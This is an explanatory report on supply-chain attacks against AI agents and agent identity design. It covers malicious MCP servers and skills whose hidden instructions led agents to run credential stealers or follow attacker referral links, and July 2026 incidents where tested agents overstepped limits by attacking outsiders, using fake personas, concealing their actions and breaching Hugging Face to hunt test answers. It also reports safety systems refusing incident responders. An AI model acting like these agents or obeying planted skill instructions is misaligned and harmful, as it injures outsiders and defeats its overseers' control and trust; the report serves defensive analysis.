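An npm package called `postmark-mcp` offered the kind of email server described above. According to the security company Koi, its developer copied the code from Postmark's genuine GitHub project of the same name. Fifteen versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added a line that secretly BCC'd outgoing mail to the developer.

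Users who looked into the package would have found working code and a developer with a real name and many legitimate projects on GitHub. However, Postmark's documentation did not mention the package, and Postmark says it had never published an MCP server on npm.

The package's 15 clean versions also covered only about two days. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first version to 15 September 2025, and the malicious version 1.0.16 came out on 17 September. Koi's warning describes a much longer period, in which tools are legitimate for months before they turn malicious.

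The extra line changed nothing that the model or the user normally sees. In the malicious code that Snyk published, the tool's description lists no BCC field, and the confirmation returned to the model includes only the recipient and subject. The code also shows that Koi exaggerated slightly in saying the package copied every email, because a second tool, for sending mail from templates, did not contain the extra line.

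Koi estimated that the package sent the developer 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, a figure it calls a guess. It assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and that each of those 300 was an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm, so the "weekly" figure covers most of the package's life. Automated systems often download every new npm release, and this package had more than 15 releases in three days, so the number of real users may have been far below 300.

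The acceptance rule allowed the developer to publish `postmark-mcp` because nobody else held that name on npm. A signature would have correctly identified him, and better account security would not have stopped him. The missing check was whether Postmark had authorised him to use its name. He deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but this did not remove copies people had already installed.

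### ClawHub, early 2026

ClawHub is OpenClaw's marketplace for skills. In February 2026, anyone could publish there with a `SKILL.md` file and a week-old GitHub account, according to Snyk. ClawHub required no signature or security review.

Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with help from an OpenClaw agent, and a researcher validated each finding. Koi identified 341 malicious skills, 335 of them from one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. A typical malicious skill had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that listed another program to install first. On Windows, this program came as a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners cannot look inside. On a Mac, a command copied from a text-sharing site installed a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

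Users could check little beyond the name and the documentation. These skills were malicious from the start, so no one could have approved a clean version. But the harmful program was stored elsewhere, and Unit 42 points out that attackers could replace it without editing the published skill.

Koi first found that 12% of the skills in the marketplace were malicious. By 16 February it had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, which was more than double its first count but a smaller share, about 8%. Koi counted listings, not attackers or victims, and many listings were near-copies with random letters added to the name.

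Other audits produced different totals. OpenSourceMalware reported a group of 28 malicious skills from 27 to 29 January and a second group of 386 from 31 January to 2 February, all of which used the same control server. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 skills, classed only 49 as likely malicious. Timing may explain part of the gap, since hundreds of the malicious skills appeared within three days.

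ClawHub then began screening skills with VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus products, and with its own scanner, ClawScan. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that neither had blocked. One contained 22 megabytes of padding to evade scanners, many of which skip very large files. It was still available in mid-May, two months after another security company had exposed it.

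Another of the five, `money-radar`, gave financial advice. Its instructions told the agent to begin every task by fetching a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and to always use the referral links in that list. The publisher could therefore change what the agent recommended at any time without changing the installed skill. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them, and on 1 June ClawHub announced further screening with NVIDIA.

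### What Snyk counted as a flaw

Snyk scanned 3,984 skills in early February 2026 and found at least one security flaw in 1,467 of them, or 36.8%. Snyk counted a skill as flawed if it fell into any of eight categories.

| Category | Severity | Share of ClawHub skills |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden or deceptive instructions to the model (prompt injection) | Critical | 2.6% |
| Malicious code | Critical | 5.3% |
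| Downloads from suspicious sources | Critical | 10.9% |
| Careless handling of passwords and keys | High | 7.1% |
| Passwords or keys written into the skill | High | 10.9% |
| Reading content from untrusted third parties | Medium | 17.7% |
| Instructions or code fetched from outside while running | Medium | 2.9% |
| Direct access to money | Medium | 8.7% |

Snyk found prompt injection in 2.6% of skills, according to its own table. Its headline gives the figure as 36%, but that is the share of skills with a flaw of any kind.

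The largest category includes skills that read web pages, which Snyk acknowledges is often their whole purpose. This is still a risk, because a stranger can put instructions for the agent on a page. But a skill that summarises news articles or pays bills counts as flawed even if its author did nothing wrong. Snyk says explicitly that the 283 skills that mishandled credentials were not active malware.

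The narrower figures are more useful for judging how common attacks are. Snyk found a critical flaw in 534 skills (13.4%) and confirmed malicious content in 76 (1.9%). The true number of malicious skills may be higher, since people reviewed only several hundred skills by hand. Snyk counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted copies republished under other names separately. Snyk sells scanning tools, so it benefits commercially from a high figure.

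Snyk's scan found no critical flaws in the 100 most popular skills on another registry, skills.sh. This suggests that users could reduce their risk by choosing popular skills, but five months later an attacker got malicious skills onto the registry's trending list.

### Cloned skills that changed later, July 2026

The company Vercel runs skills.sh. In August 2026 Zenity Labs reported that an attacker had cloned the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and altered the clones after they had begun to attract users.

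| Date | What the attacker or the platforms did |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copies Paperclip's whole repository to `getpaperclipai`, a lookalike of the real GitHub account `paperclipai` |
| 5 July | The cloned skills appear on skills.sh, identical to the originals |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the repository |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a malicious installation guide to the skills, which reach eighth place on the trending list |
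| 30 July | The attacker adds code that runs automatically when someone installs the cloned program |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove the skills and repositories |

A user who inspected the skills on 5 July, or compared them line by line with Paperclip's originals, would have found no sign of a problem except the account name.

Some skills.sh pages include a security audit. The example in skills.sh's *Security Audit* (2026), which covers a skill other than the Paperclip clones, gives the date and time of the analysis. An audit of the Paperclip clones on 5 July could have correctly listed the skill files as clean but been out of date six days later.

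The attacker exploited the way agents load skills in stages. The main files described ordinary tasks and referred to the installation guide, which the agent would open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. In the guide, the attacker told the agent to download and run a program that searched for more than 100 kinds of credential file. The attacker also warned against the genuine npm package and called their own copy the only supported version.

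By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family. Zenity stresses that this is not a count of people, because the registry counts repeated installs and the total combines several skills from one repository, some with nearly 300,000 installs each. If everyone had installed all six skills that were trending on 11 July, 1.7 million installs would represent about 280,000 installations of the set. Even then, many of those agents may never have opened the guide, and Zenity does not know how many victims there were.

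The same attacker published the credential stealer in two PyPI packages. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills remained available for three weeks after they became malicious. Scanners for Python packages look for harmful code, but the skills contained written instructions with a short command that fetched the code from elsewhere.

The second PyPI package came from a GitHub pipeline that used trusted publishing. The pipeline sent PyPI a file that the attacker had uploaded by hand, while the public source code beside it was harmless. Trusted publishing correctly linked the package to the attacker's repository but gave users no reason to trust it.

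According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, Zenity also found dozens of other dangerous skills and hundreds of empty names reserved, apparently for later attacks. Removing a skill from the registry does not delete it from users' machines.

### Which defences would have worked

The table applies four defences to `postmark-mcp`, the Paperclip clones and `money-radar`, assuming that the user first approved a clean version where one existed.

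| Defence | postmark-mcp | Paperclip clones | money-radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the publisher with the one named on the vendor's website | Blocks it | Blocks it | No help, since it imitated nobody |
| Keep the approved version, fixed by digest | Blocks it | Blocks it | No help |
| Ask for consent again when the description or instructions change | No help | Blocks it, if the check covers every file | No help |
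| Limit the kinds of resource it may use | No help | Little help | No help |

The official MCP Registry, which is still in preview, ties each server's name to an account or a web domain. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, someone who logs in as the GitHub user `alice` can publish only under names that begin with `io.github.alice/`. To use a company's domain in a name, a publisher must prove control of the domain. If the code is an npm package, the package must also contain the server's registered name, according to another page of the documentation, which stops people from listing someone else's package as their own.

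Under these rules, the developer of `postmark-mcp` could not have used a name based on Postmark's domain. But the Paperclip attacker could presumably have published as `io.github.getpaperclipai`, because the attacker controlled that account. Users would still have had to notice the extra letters. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the registry also leaves scanning of the servers' code to others.

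npm offers a similar protection through scoped names, which begin with a prefix that one account controls. It works only if users include the prefix. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records a malicious package that took the name `mcp-server-postgres`, imitating an official server whose name has a prefix.

Pinning a component's version by digest would not have protected anyone who first approved the Paperclip clones after 11 July. It also cannot cover material that a component fetches while running, as `money-radar` did. Pinning does not work for a tool server at a web address either, because, as with a hosted model, the user never receives a file to check.

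**Signed manifests.** A publisher can sign a manifest, which lists a component's files, descriptions and permissions. But in all three cases the publisher made the component malicious and could have signed its manifest. A signature would still have helped a company that accepted only signers it had confirmed with Postmark or Paperclip.

An agent program can record each tool's description when the user approves it, and ask for approval again if the description changes. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes this easier. A server's tool list no longer varies between connections, so the program can compare it with an earlier copy (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The AI Alliance, an industry group, adds that servers now specify how long a list will remain current, so the program can fetch it again when it expires. Tools that display their own buttons and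 forms must declare the templates beforehand, and clicks in them go through the same consent process as other tool calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Checking descriptions would have missed the change to `postmark-mcp`, because only the code changed. Asking users to approve every code change would catch it, but users who are prompted for each minor update are likely to approve without reading. Practitioners at a 2025 industry meeting suggested a compromise, which *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) calls "capability-change diffs". Reviewers would check whether an update adds abilities, such as opening network connections or starting other programs. This would have exposed the code added to the Paperclip repository on 6 July. It would probably have missed the BCC line, because `postmark-mcp` could already send email.

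### A permission model for skills

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, proposes that each skill declare the resources it needs. There are eight kinds of resource, among them files, the network, the command line and databases. For each one, the skill declares a level of access: none, read, write or admin, in increasing order. A program called SkillFortify then examines the skill and infers what it actually uses. The skill passes if, for every resource $r$:

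$$\text{Inferred}(r) \le \text{Declared}(r)$$

Suppose a skill that reports tide times declares that it only reads from the network. If its instructions include a command that uploads data, SkillFortify infers write access and reports a violation because this exceeds the declared access. A company can also set a maximum level of access. SkillFortify then rejects any version that needs more and records the accepted versions and their digests in a lock file.

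Bhardwaj proves that if SkillFortify reports no violation, a skill cannot exceed its declared access, but the proof applies only to behaviours that the model covers. SkillFortify infers access from recognisable patterns, such as web addresses and shell commands, so it can miss a command that a skill assembles while running. Bhardwaj also describes a way to enforce the access limits while a skill runs, but has not built it, and leaves signing to future work.

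In a test on 270 malicious and 270 benign skills, SkillFortify detected 250 of the malicious ones (92.6%) and raised no false alarms. It caught every skill that opened a remote connection for an attacker, but only four of the eight with misleadingly similar names. It caught none of the eight that copied the name of a company's private skill, because detecting those requires a list of the private names.

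These figures probably overstate how well it would perform on a real marketplace. A program generated all 540 skills, and the harmless ones contained nothing suspicious, whereas real skills often run commands and use the network for legitimate reasons. The test also provides little evidence about the permission model, because simple matching against known attack patterns found all 250. An additional analysis of how data moves through a skill found no others, which Bhardwaj reports as a negative result.

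The three cases also show that eight kinds of resource are too few. An email tool needs to write to the network, an installer needs the command line, and a financial adviser needs to read current prices, so each malicious component could have accurately declared the access it used. A narrower rule, allowing mail only to the recipient the model specified, would have blocked the BCCs. Postmark, or software between the tool and Postmark, would have had to enforce that rule, because the tool's code was malicious.

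## AI agents that attacked software projects and a model hub in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked outsiders in two separate incidents. The agents had no malicious component installed, such as a skill that turns an agent against its own user, and nobody had told them to attack real people or companies. For the tests, the testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions of the models have.

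### A malicious contribution from a test run

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure AI agents' hacking skill. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data, and AISI gave the agents internet access to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions that went beyond the test.

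| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

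One agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. So even a maintainer who had worked out that an account belonged to an AI agent could not have assumed the same agent was still using it.

The difficulty of the task explains some of this behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. But some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way, so *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examined how the model's failure to stay within limits had contributed.

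Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation for the technical report on that investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so an honest mistake about what was real cannot explain all the attacks. Other companies' models produced similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

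Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same nine runs. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarises the company's verdict as severe overreach and dishonesty. Nine of 43 runs is about 21%, but that rate applies to a very hard task with safeguards off. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

### Comparison with the xz backdoor

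Jia Tan, the account behind the 2024 xz-utils backdoor, also benefited from pressure by other accounts. In 2022, people with little other history in the project complained on its mailing list that the sole maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow, and urged him to bring in someone else. Jia Tan had been sending useful changes since 2021 and could commit code directly by the end of 2022. The backdoored releases followed in early 2024. Many investigators suspect that one party ran all these accounts, but nobody has publicly identified that party.

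Collin and the maintainer in the AISI case both dealt with groups of fake personas, and neither could tell who or what was contributing. The Mythos 5 agent sought approval for one piece of code, which the maintainer could read and reject. Collin had to decide whether to give Jia Tan authority over the project, and the evidence available to him was a long run of good work.

Somebody had to do useful work for more than two years to build that record. Agents could make such a record much easier to build, because one operator could run many helpful personas in many projects at once. AISI's test does not show whether an agent would keep up such work for years, since all the unsanctioned activity took place within four days.

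### Proving who contributes, and the case for anonymity

One proposed remedy is a personhood credential. An issuer, such as a government, checks once that an applicant is a real person and gives each person only one credential. The holder can then prove to a site like GitHub that they have one without revealing their name. The site receives a pseudonym that stays the same on each visit, so one person cannot open five accounts and pose as five people.

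This would have made the Mythos 5 agent's fake supporters harder to create. It would have done little against Jia Tan, because a real person can pass a personhood check, and a group of people can get one credential for each member. A person can also lend a credential to an agent. It also would not have stopped the stock comments that buried the warning about LiteLLM in March, since most of those accounts seemed to belong to real developers.

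Other schemes try to make contributors accountable. The Linux kernel project requires contributors to sign off on their changes under a known identity. Debian, which distributes a version of Linux, asks prospective developers to have existing developers sign their cryptographic keys, usually after meeting in person. Having to meet in person would have been an obstacle for an AI agent and perhaps for Jia Tan. But an intelligence service can send somebody with convincing identity documents, and other developers might have vouched for Jia Tan after two years of good work.

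Compulsory identification would also exclude honest people. A developer of software that evades censorship may be arrested if the government learns her name. Others want to avoid harassment or keep their work separate from an employer, and some lack documents that the issuer accepts. Attackers could also try to steal a database that links developers to their legal names.

Defenders of anonymous contribution can add that the maintainer in the AISI case rejected the code without knowing who had sent it, which fits SLSA's principle of trusting code rather than individuals. But AISI warns that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance. Reviewers are also short of time, and agents can produce submissions far faster than volunteers can read them.

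A project could ask for more identification as a contributor gains more power. Anyone could propose a change anonymously, but people who approve changes or publish releases would have to be accountable to somebody. This would keep most of the benefits of anonymity and concentrate the checks on the kind of access Jia Tan obtained. It would be hardest to do in projects like xz-utils, where one overworked volunteer had nobody to share the vetting with.

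### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

The second incident was a much larger intrusion by agents from OpenAI's internal testing. In the test, ExploitGym, agents have to exploit flaws in software, and some began looking for the answers on other companies' systems. An internal research model caused most of the damage, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

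| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 to 13 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |
| 21 | OpenAI announces its responsibility |

The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers through a malicious dataset. Fortune (2026) reports that they took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The rest let them run code on dozens of servers, gain full control of at least one, and collect credentials for databases, cloud services and code repositories. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds details from Hugging Face's later findings. The agents reached five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a link to test problems or solutions. Hugging Face's controls blocked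 84 attempts on its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still opened one secret object containing 136 keys.

The breach did not improve any test scores. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they had concluded from a public description of ExploitGym that the grader would also check how they obtained it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

### Whether anyone altered a hosted model

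Users of the hub most needed to know whether the models they downloaded were still the ones their publishers had uploaded. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (hosted applications), but does not explain how the company checked. The company gave a stronger assurance about its own container images and published packages, which it said it had "verified clean".

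According to later findings that Dubach describes, the agents had obtained write permissions, but Hugging Face found no unauthorized code change, workflow change, container image or package that shipped to users. This finding covers the software that Hugging Face publishes, not the millions of models that other people upload.

OpenAI reports that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset on the hub. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hugging Face's account, because adding data to a public dataset is different from altering someone else's model.

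The agents probably did not change any hosted models. They were looking for test answers and had no apparent reason to alter weights, and Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of their actions to examine. An intruder with a different motive, such as a criminal group, might have used the same access to replace a popular model.

Anyone who had recorded a model's digests before 9 July could check for tampering by downloading the model again and comparing. Publishers could compare the hosted files with their own originals. If a publisher had signed the files with a key kept outside Hugging Face, users could verify the signature without relying on the hub. Users who first downloaded an unsigned model during the attack had to rely on the hub's investigation or ask the publisher for the digests.

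### Finding out who the intruder was

Hugging Face's responders could tell from the number and pattern of the intruder's actions that it was an autonomous system of agents, but they could not tell which model powered it. The agents had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials, all with write permission, that users had accidentally exposed on the internet. Some of the activity therefore appeared under the names of people who had nothing to do with it. A personhood check on those accounts would not have helped, because their owners were real people.

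OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke certain credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and so discovered that its own agents were the intruder. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this discovery and draws on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

Hugging Face contained the attack before it knew the source, by closing the flaws, revoking credentials and rebuilding the affected servers. Identifying the source later allowed OpenAI to examine the agents' recorded reasoning and establish what they had been looking for. Those records strengthened the case that nobody had tampered with the models.

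### When models refuse to help defenders

To reconstruct the attack quickly, Hugging Face first tried analysing the log with leading commercial models. The requests contained large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety systems blocked them. Hugging Face explained that these systems "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model on its own servers also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

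A defender and an attacker may paste in the same command, so a provider cannot tell them apart from the request alone and has to know who is asking. AI companies could reply that they already offered a way to verify this. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved defenders more freedom to use its models for security work, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to it after the breach (OpenAI, 2026). A company that enrols before an attack should meet fewer refusals during one.

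The reply is fair as advice to large companies, but it didn't help Hugging Face that week. A small organisation may not hear of such a programme until it needs one, and an intrusion over a weekend leaves little time to apply. Approved defenders' logins also become targets, because an attacker who steals one gains the same freedom. The provider would then have verified the defender's identity, but someone else would be using it. PyPI had a similar problem in the second LiteLLM attack, on 21 October 2026, when an intruder published malware through the project's approved workflow.

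Hugging Face concluded instead that companies should have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. They need no one's approval to use an open model this way, but attackers can run the same models. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. A company can make both preparations, enrolling with a provider and keeping an open model for data too sensitive to send out.

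### Reliance on one hub, and its sale to Nvidia

The breach mattered beyond Hugging Face because many organisations depend on it. Huang (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, writes in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the hub has more than 3 million models, 18 million users and 200,000 companies. On 3 September 2026, seven weeks after the breach became public, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy the hub for about $12.9 billion.

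Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. The US Justice Department has been asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report described by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) presents the purchase as a way for Nvidia to increase its control over the software behind the AI supply chain.

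Huang promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia's hardware. He also expects Nvidia's engineers to improve its reliability and safety, which would be welcome after the July attacks. But Nvidia sells chips and is already the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub. If the sale goes through, Nvidia will also decide which names to retire, which publishers to mark as verified and which uploads to remove.

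When Hugging Face changes owner, digests and signatures will stay the same and scripts that fetch models will keep working. A company that trusted Hugging Face partly because it was independent of the chipmakers would have to reconsider, but nothing in its software will prompt it to. It can reduce its dependence on any owner by keeping private copies of the models it uses and getting publishers' signing identities from the publishers' own websites. Replacing Hugging Face as a place to find new models is harder, because a rival hub would need to attract both publishers and their users.

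## Giving AI agents identities and limited permissions

Some of what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026 appeared under other people's names. Companies often create similar confusion by letting their agents work through an employee's account. An agent needs a login to change code or send email, and the quickest way to provide one is to copy a person's.

### Borrowed logins

Suppose Ana, an engineer at the shipping company, wants a coding agent to fix a bug in the booking system. She pastes her own access token into the agent's settings. The agent only needs to read one repository and propose a change to it, but it can now do anything Ana's token allows, in every repository it reaches, until the token expires or somebody revokes it.

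The company also loses track of who did what. If a customer table disappears, the log will attribute the deletion to Ana's account, whether Ana, the agent or a thief with a copy of the token deleted it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, criticises shared credentials mainly for this loss of accountability. The problem is most serious in fields such as finance and healthcare, where an organisation may have to prove who carried out a transaction. It also arises when an agent runs on Ana's laptop under her user account, even if no one copies a token.

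Other companies give several agents the same API key, which hides even which agent acted. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% relied on shared keys.

Many employees have more access than they need, but most never use the excess. NIST argues that excess access is riskier for agents because they work faster and may try many routes to a goal, including using credentials left exposed. OpenAI's agents did this at Hugging Face. A hijacked agent with too much access can also be hard to detect. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on government guidance, describes agents that approve payments or change contracts while their activity looks legitimate in the audit log.

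Ana could approve every action herself, but people who receive constant requests start to click "allow" without reading. An agent with its own identity and narrow permissions needs fewer approvals because it can't take most dangerous actions.

### An identity for the running program

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for workload identities, and SPIRE is the reference software that issues them. For Ana's coding agent, the process would work like this:

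1. An administrator registers a name, such as `spiffe://shipping.example/agents/coder`, and lists the properties a program must have to receive it. These can include the user account the program runs under and the digest of its container image.
2. When the agent starts, it asks a SPIRE helper on the same machine for an identity. It does not need a password or key to do so.
3. The helper gets the agent's properties from the operating system and the container platform, so it does not have to take the agent's word for them.
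4. If the properties match the registered ones, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or signed token that contains the name.
5. The agent presents this credential to other services, which can prove their own identities to the agent in the same way.

Another program on that machine cannot get the coding agent's identity simply by requesting it, because the program's properties will not match. An intruder who controls the whole machine might deceive the helper, which is one reason some systems use hardware-backed proofs.

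Otsuka and colleagues consider this the most mature part of agent identity, and report that the payments company Block already uses SPIFFE with OAuth in production. But a SPIFFE name does not show whom the agent is working for or determine what it may do.

### A token with two names

OAuth, the standard behind most screens where you allow an app to use your account, can supply the missing information through a procedure called token exchange. The agent sends an authorization server its own credential and a token from Ana. The server checks both, determines what this agent may do for Ana, and issues a new token that identifies Ana and the agent separately. Ana's original token should be valid only for this exchange, since otherwise the agent would again hold a credential with all her access.

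Slightly simplified, the new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `https://login.shipping.example` | The server that issued the token |
| `sub` | `ana@shipping.example` | The person the agent is working for |
| `act` | `spiffe://shipping.example/agents/coder` | The agent doing the work |
| `aud` | `https://code.shipping.example` | The only service that should accept the token |
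| `scope` | `booking:read booking:propose` | Read the booking repository and propose changes to it |
| `exp` | `1796378400` | Expires at 10:00 UTC on 4 December 2026 |
| `cnf` | A digest of the agent's public key | The key that must accompany each request |

The code host can now record that the coding agent proposed a change on Ana's behalf. If the agent tries to delete the repository, the host refuses, even though Ana could delete it herself.

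The `cnf` field helps prevent the use of stolen tokens. Most tokens work for whoever presents them, but here the agent must also sign each request with its private key. DPoP does this for web requests, using a signature that covers details such as the address and the time. If the exposed Hugging Face credentials had been tied to private keys, OpenAI's agents could not have used them without those keys. The protection is weaker against an intruder inside the agent's own process, who can probably use the key as well. The intruder in the TanStack attack had that kind of access to the release pipeline.

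Agents often work long after the user has closed her browser. If an action then needs fresh approval, the authorization server can send a request to her phone and issue the token once she accepts. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with the number of actions agents take. NIST mentions the alternative of having the user approve a plan for the whole task. This reduces interruptions, but she has to understand a longer request, and the agent has to keep to the plan.

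### When one agent hires another

Ana's coding agent might ask a second agent to test its change, and the second might ask a third to look up an error message. The usual rule for such chains is that each agent may pass on some or all of its permissions but can never add any. If $S_0$ is the set of things Ana allows the first agent to do, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sets that the second and third receive, then:

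$$S_0 \supseteq S_1 \supseteq S_2$$

Likewise, no later token should outlive an earlier one. The coding agent can read the booking repository and propose changes, but it gives the testing agent only read access. A malicious web page that hijacks the testing agent therefore cannot use that agent's token to change code.

The rule is hard to enforce between companies. If Ana's code host uses the scope `booking:propose` and an outside testing service uses one called `editor`, there is no automatic way to tell which is broader. Somebody has to write down how the two sets of permissions correspond.

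A service at the end of a chain of agents also needs proof of how the permission reached it. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that could prove which person had authorised which agent to do what by the third or fourth step. A token can list the earlier agents, but the service then has to trust whichever server wrote the list.

Kurtz and Krawiecka add that a series of permitted steps can have an effect that nobody approved. For example, an agent with permission to read customer addresses for one task and to post on a public page for another could publish the addresses. They recommend "zero standing privilege", in which an agent has no access between tasks and receives only what the current task requires. This would prevent the agent from combining the two permissions if no single task needed both.

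### What a narrower token would have changed at LiteLLM

LiteLLM's Agent Platform ran coding agents that proposed changes on GitHub, and it gave them a token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. The company could instead have given them a token that expired after one hour and only let them propose changes to one repository. GitHub already issues one-hour tokens to registered apps, and an organisation can restrict them to chosen repositories and permissions.

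| Step in the October attack | Would the narrow token have blocked it? |
|---|---|
| Enter the Agent Platform with the leaked master key | No |
| Take the agents' GitHub token | No, but the stolen token would have been much weaker |
| Add secret-stealing workflows to several repositories | Yes, except perhaps in the agents' own repository |
| Collect two engineers' tokens from the builds | Only if the builds of the agents' changes could not read them |
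| Disable the protections on the release repository | Yes |
| Start and approve the release with the engineers' tokens | Only if the attacker had failed to collect those tokens |

The third and fourth steps depend on what "proposing changes" includes. To propose a change from within a repository, an agent has to add a branch, and a new branch can start an automated build. GitHub requires a separate permission to edit workflow files, so LiteLLM could have withheld that permission. But an existing workflow might still have run a test script that the attacker had altered, and that script could have read the repository's secrets. It would be safer for the agents to work in a fork, which is a separate copy of the repository. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from builds of changes proposed from a fork, unless `pull_request_target`, the trigger used in the first Trivy theft, starts the build.

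If the attacker had still obtained the engineers' tokens, they could not have disabled the release repository's protections, because that had required the owner's token. They could have used the two engineers' accounts to start a release, but the pipeline would have built LiteLLM's real code. They might then have tried to add malware to that code by proposing the change from one engineer's account and approving it from the other. That might have worked, depending on the main repository's approval rules, but the malicious code would have been publicly visible.

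The one-hour limit would have helped least. It would have made a token stolen on 10 October useless on 21 October, when the attacker overrode the protections. But the master key still worked, so the attacker could have returned for a new token whenever the old one expired. The platform would also have needed a way to request new tokens, and if it had stored a permanent key for this, the attacker could have stolen that key and requested tokens from anywhere. Those tokens would still have had the narrow permissions, so the permissions matter more than the expiry time.

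Jensen and Wang report that the attacker also obtained tokens for several other internal systems and searched those systems mainly for keys to AI model providers. A narrow GitHub token would have protected those systems only to the extent that it kept the attacker away from the build secrets.

A separate identity for the agents would also have made the attack easier to notice. An organisation's owner sometimes has good reason to change a repository's protections, but a coding agent never does. Even a refused attempt under the agents' identity would therefore have been a clear warning to anyone watching for it.

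The remedy here is entirely a matter of access control and would not have required LiteLLM to change how it signed or built anything. This supports the view that access control and artifact integrity are separate disciplines. But the company had spent months strengthening its release process, and one token held by an experimental tool outside that process was enough to defeat it. Whoever is responsible for release integrity therefore has to know about every credential that can change the pipeline, including those held by tools that don't publish anything.

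### Standards for agent identity

In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence proposed a project to show companies how to apply identity standards to AI agents. The proposal, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), is a draft concept paper, not a standard. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for the conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project was still only planned at the time of the talk on 10 November.

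In September, NIST (2026) finalised its general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the agency's series of posts on agents in October.

According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project would not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, although a later phase might. The project would therefore help a company manage its own coding agents, but would not help an open-source maintainer who receives code from an unknown agent, as happened during the AISI test in July.

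The main disagreement is over how much existing technology to keep. NIST calls today's identity standards the foundation for future agent protocols. A commenter from the company Hushmesh replied to NIST's post that a service accepting another company's agent also has to trust that company's administrators, key storage and policies, and that this requires a new architecture. SpruceID, a digital credentials company, asked NIST to compare OAuth delegation with credentials that carry specific capabilities. Both companies sell alternatives to ordinary logins. The LiteLLM case supports NIST's position for agents inside one organisation, since existing tokens would have prevented most of the damage. The Hushmesh objection is stronger for agents that work across several companies, where nobody controls all the servers.

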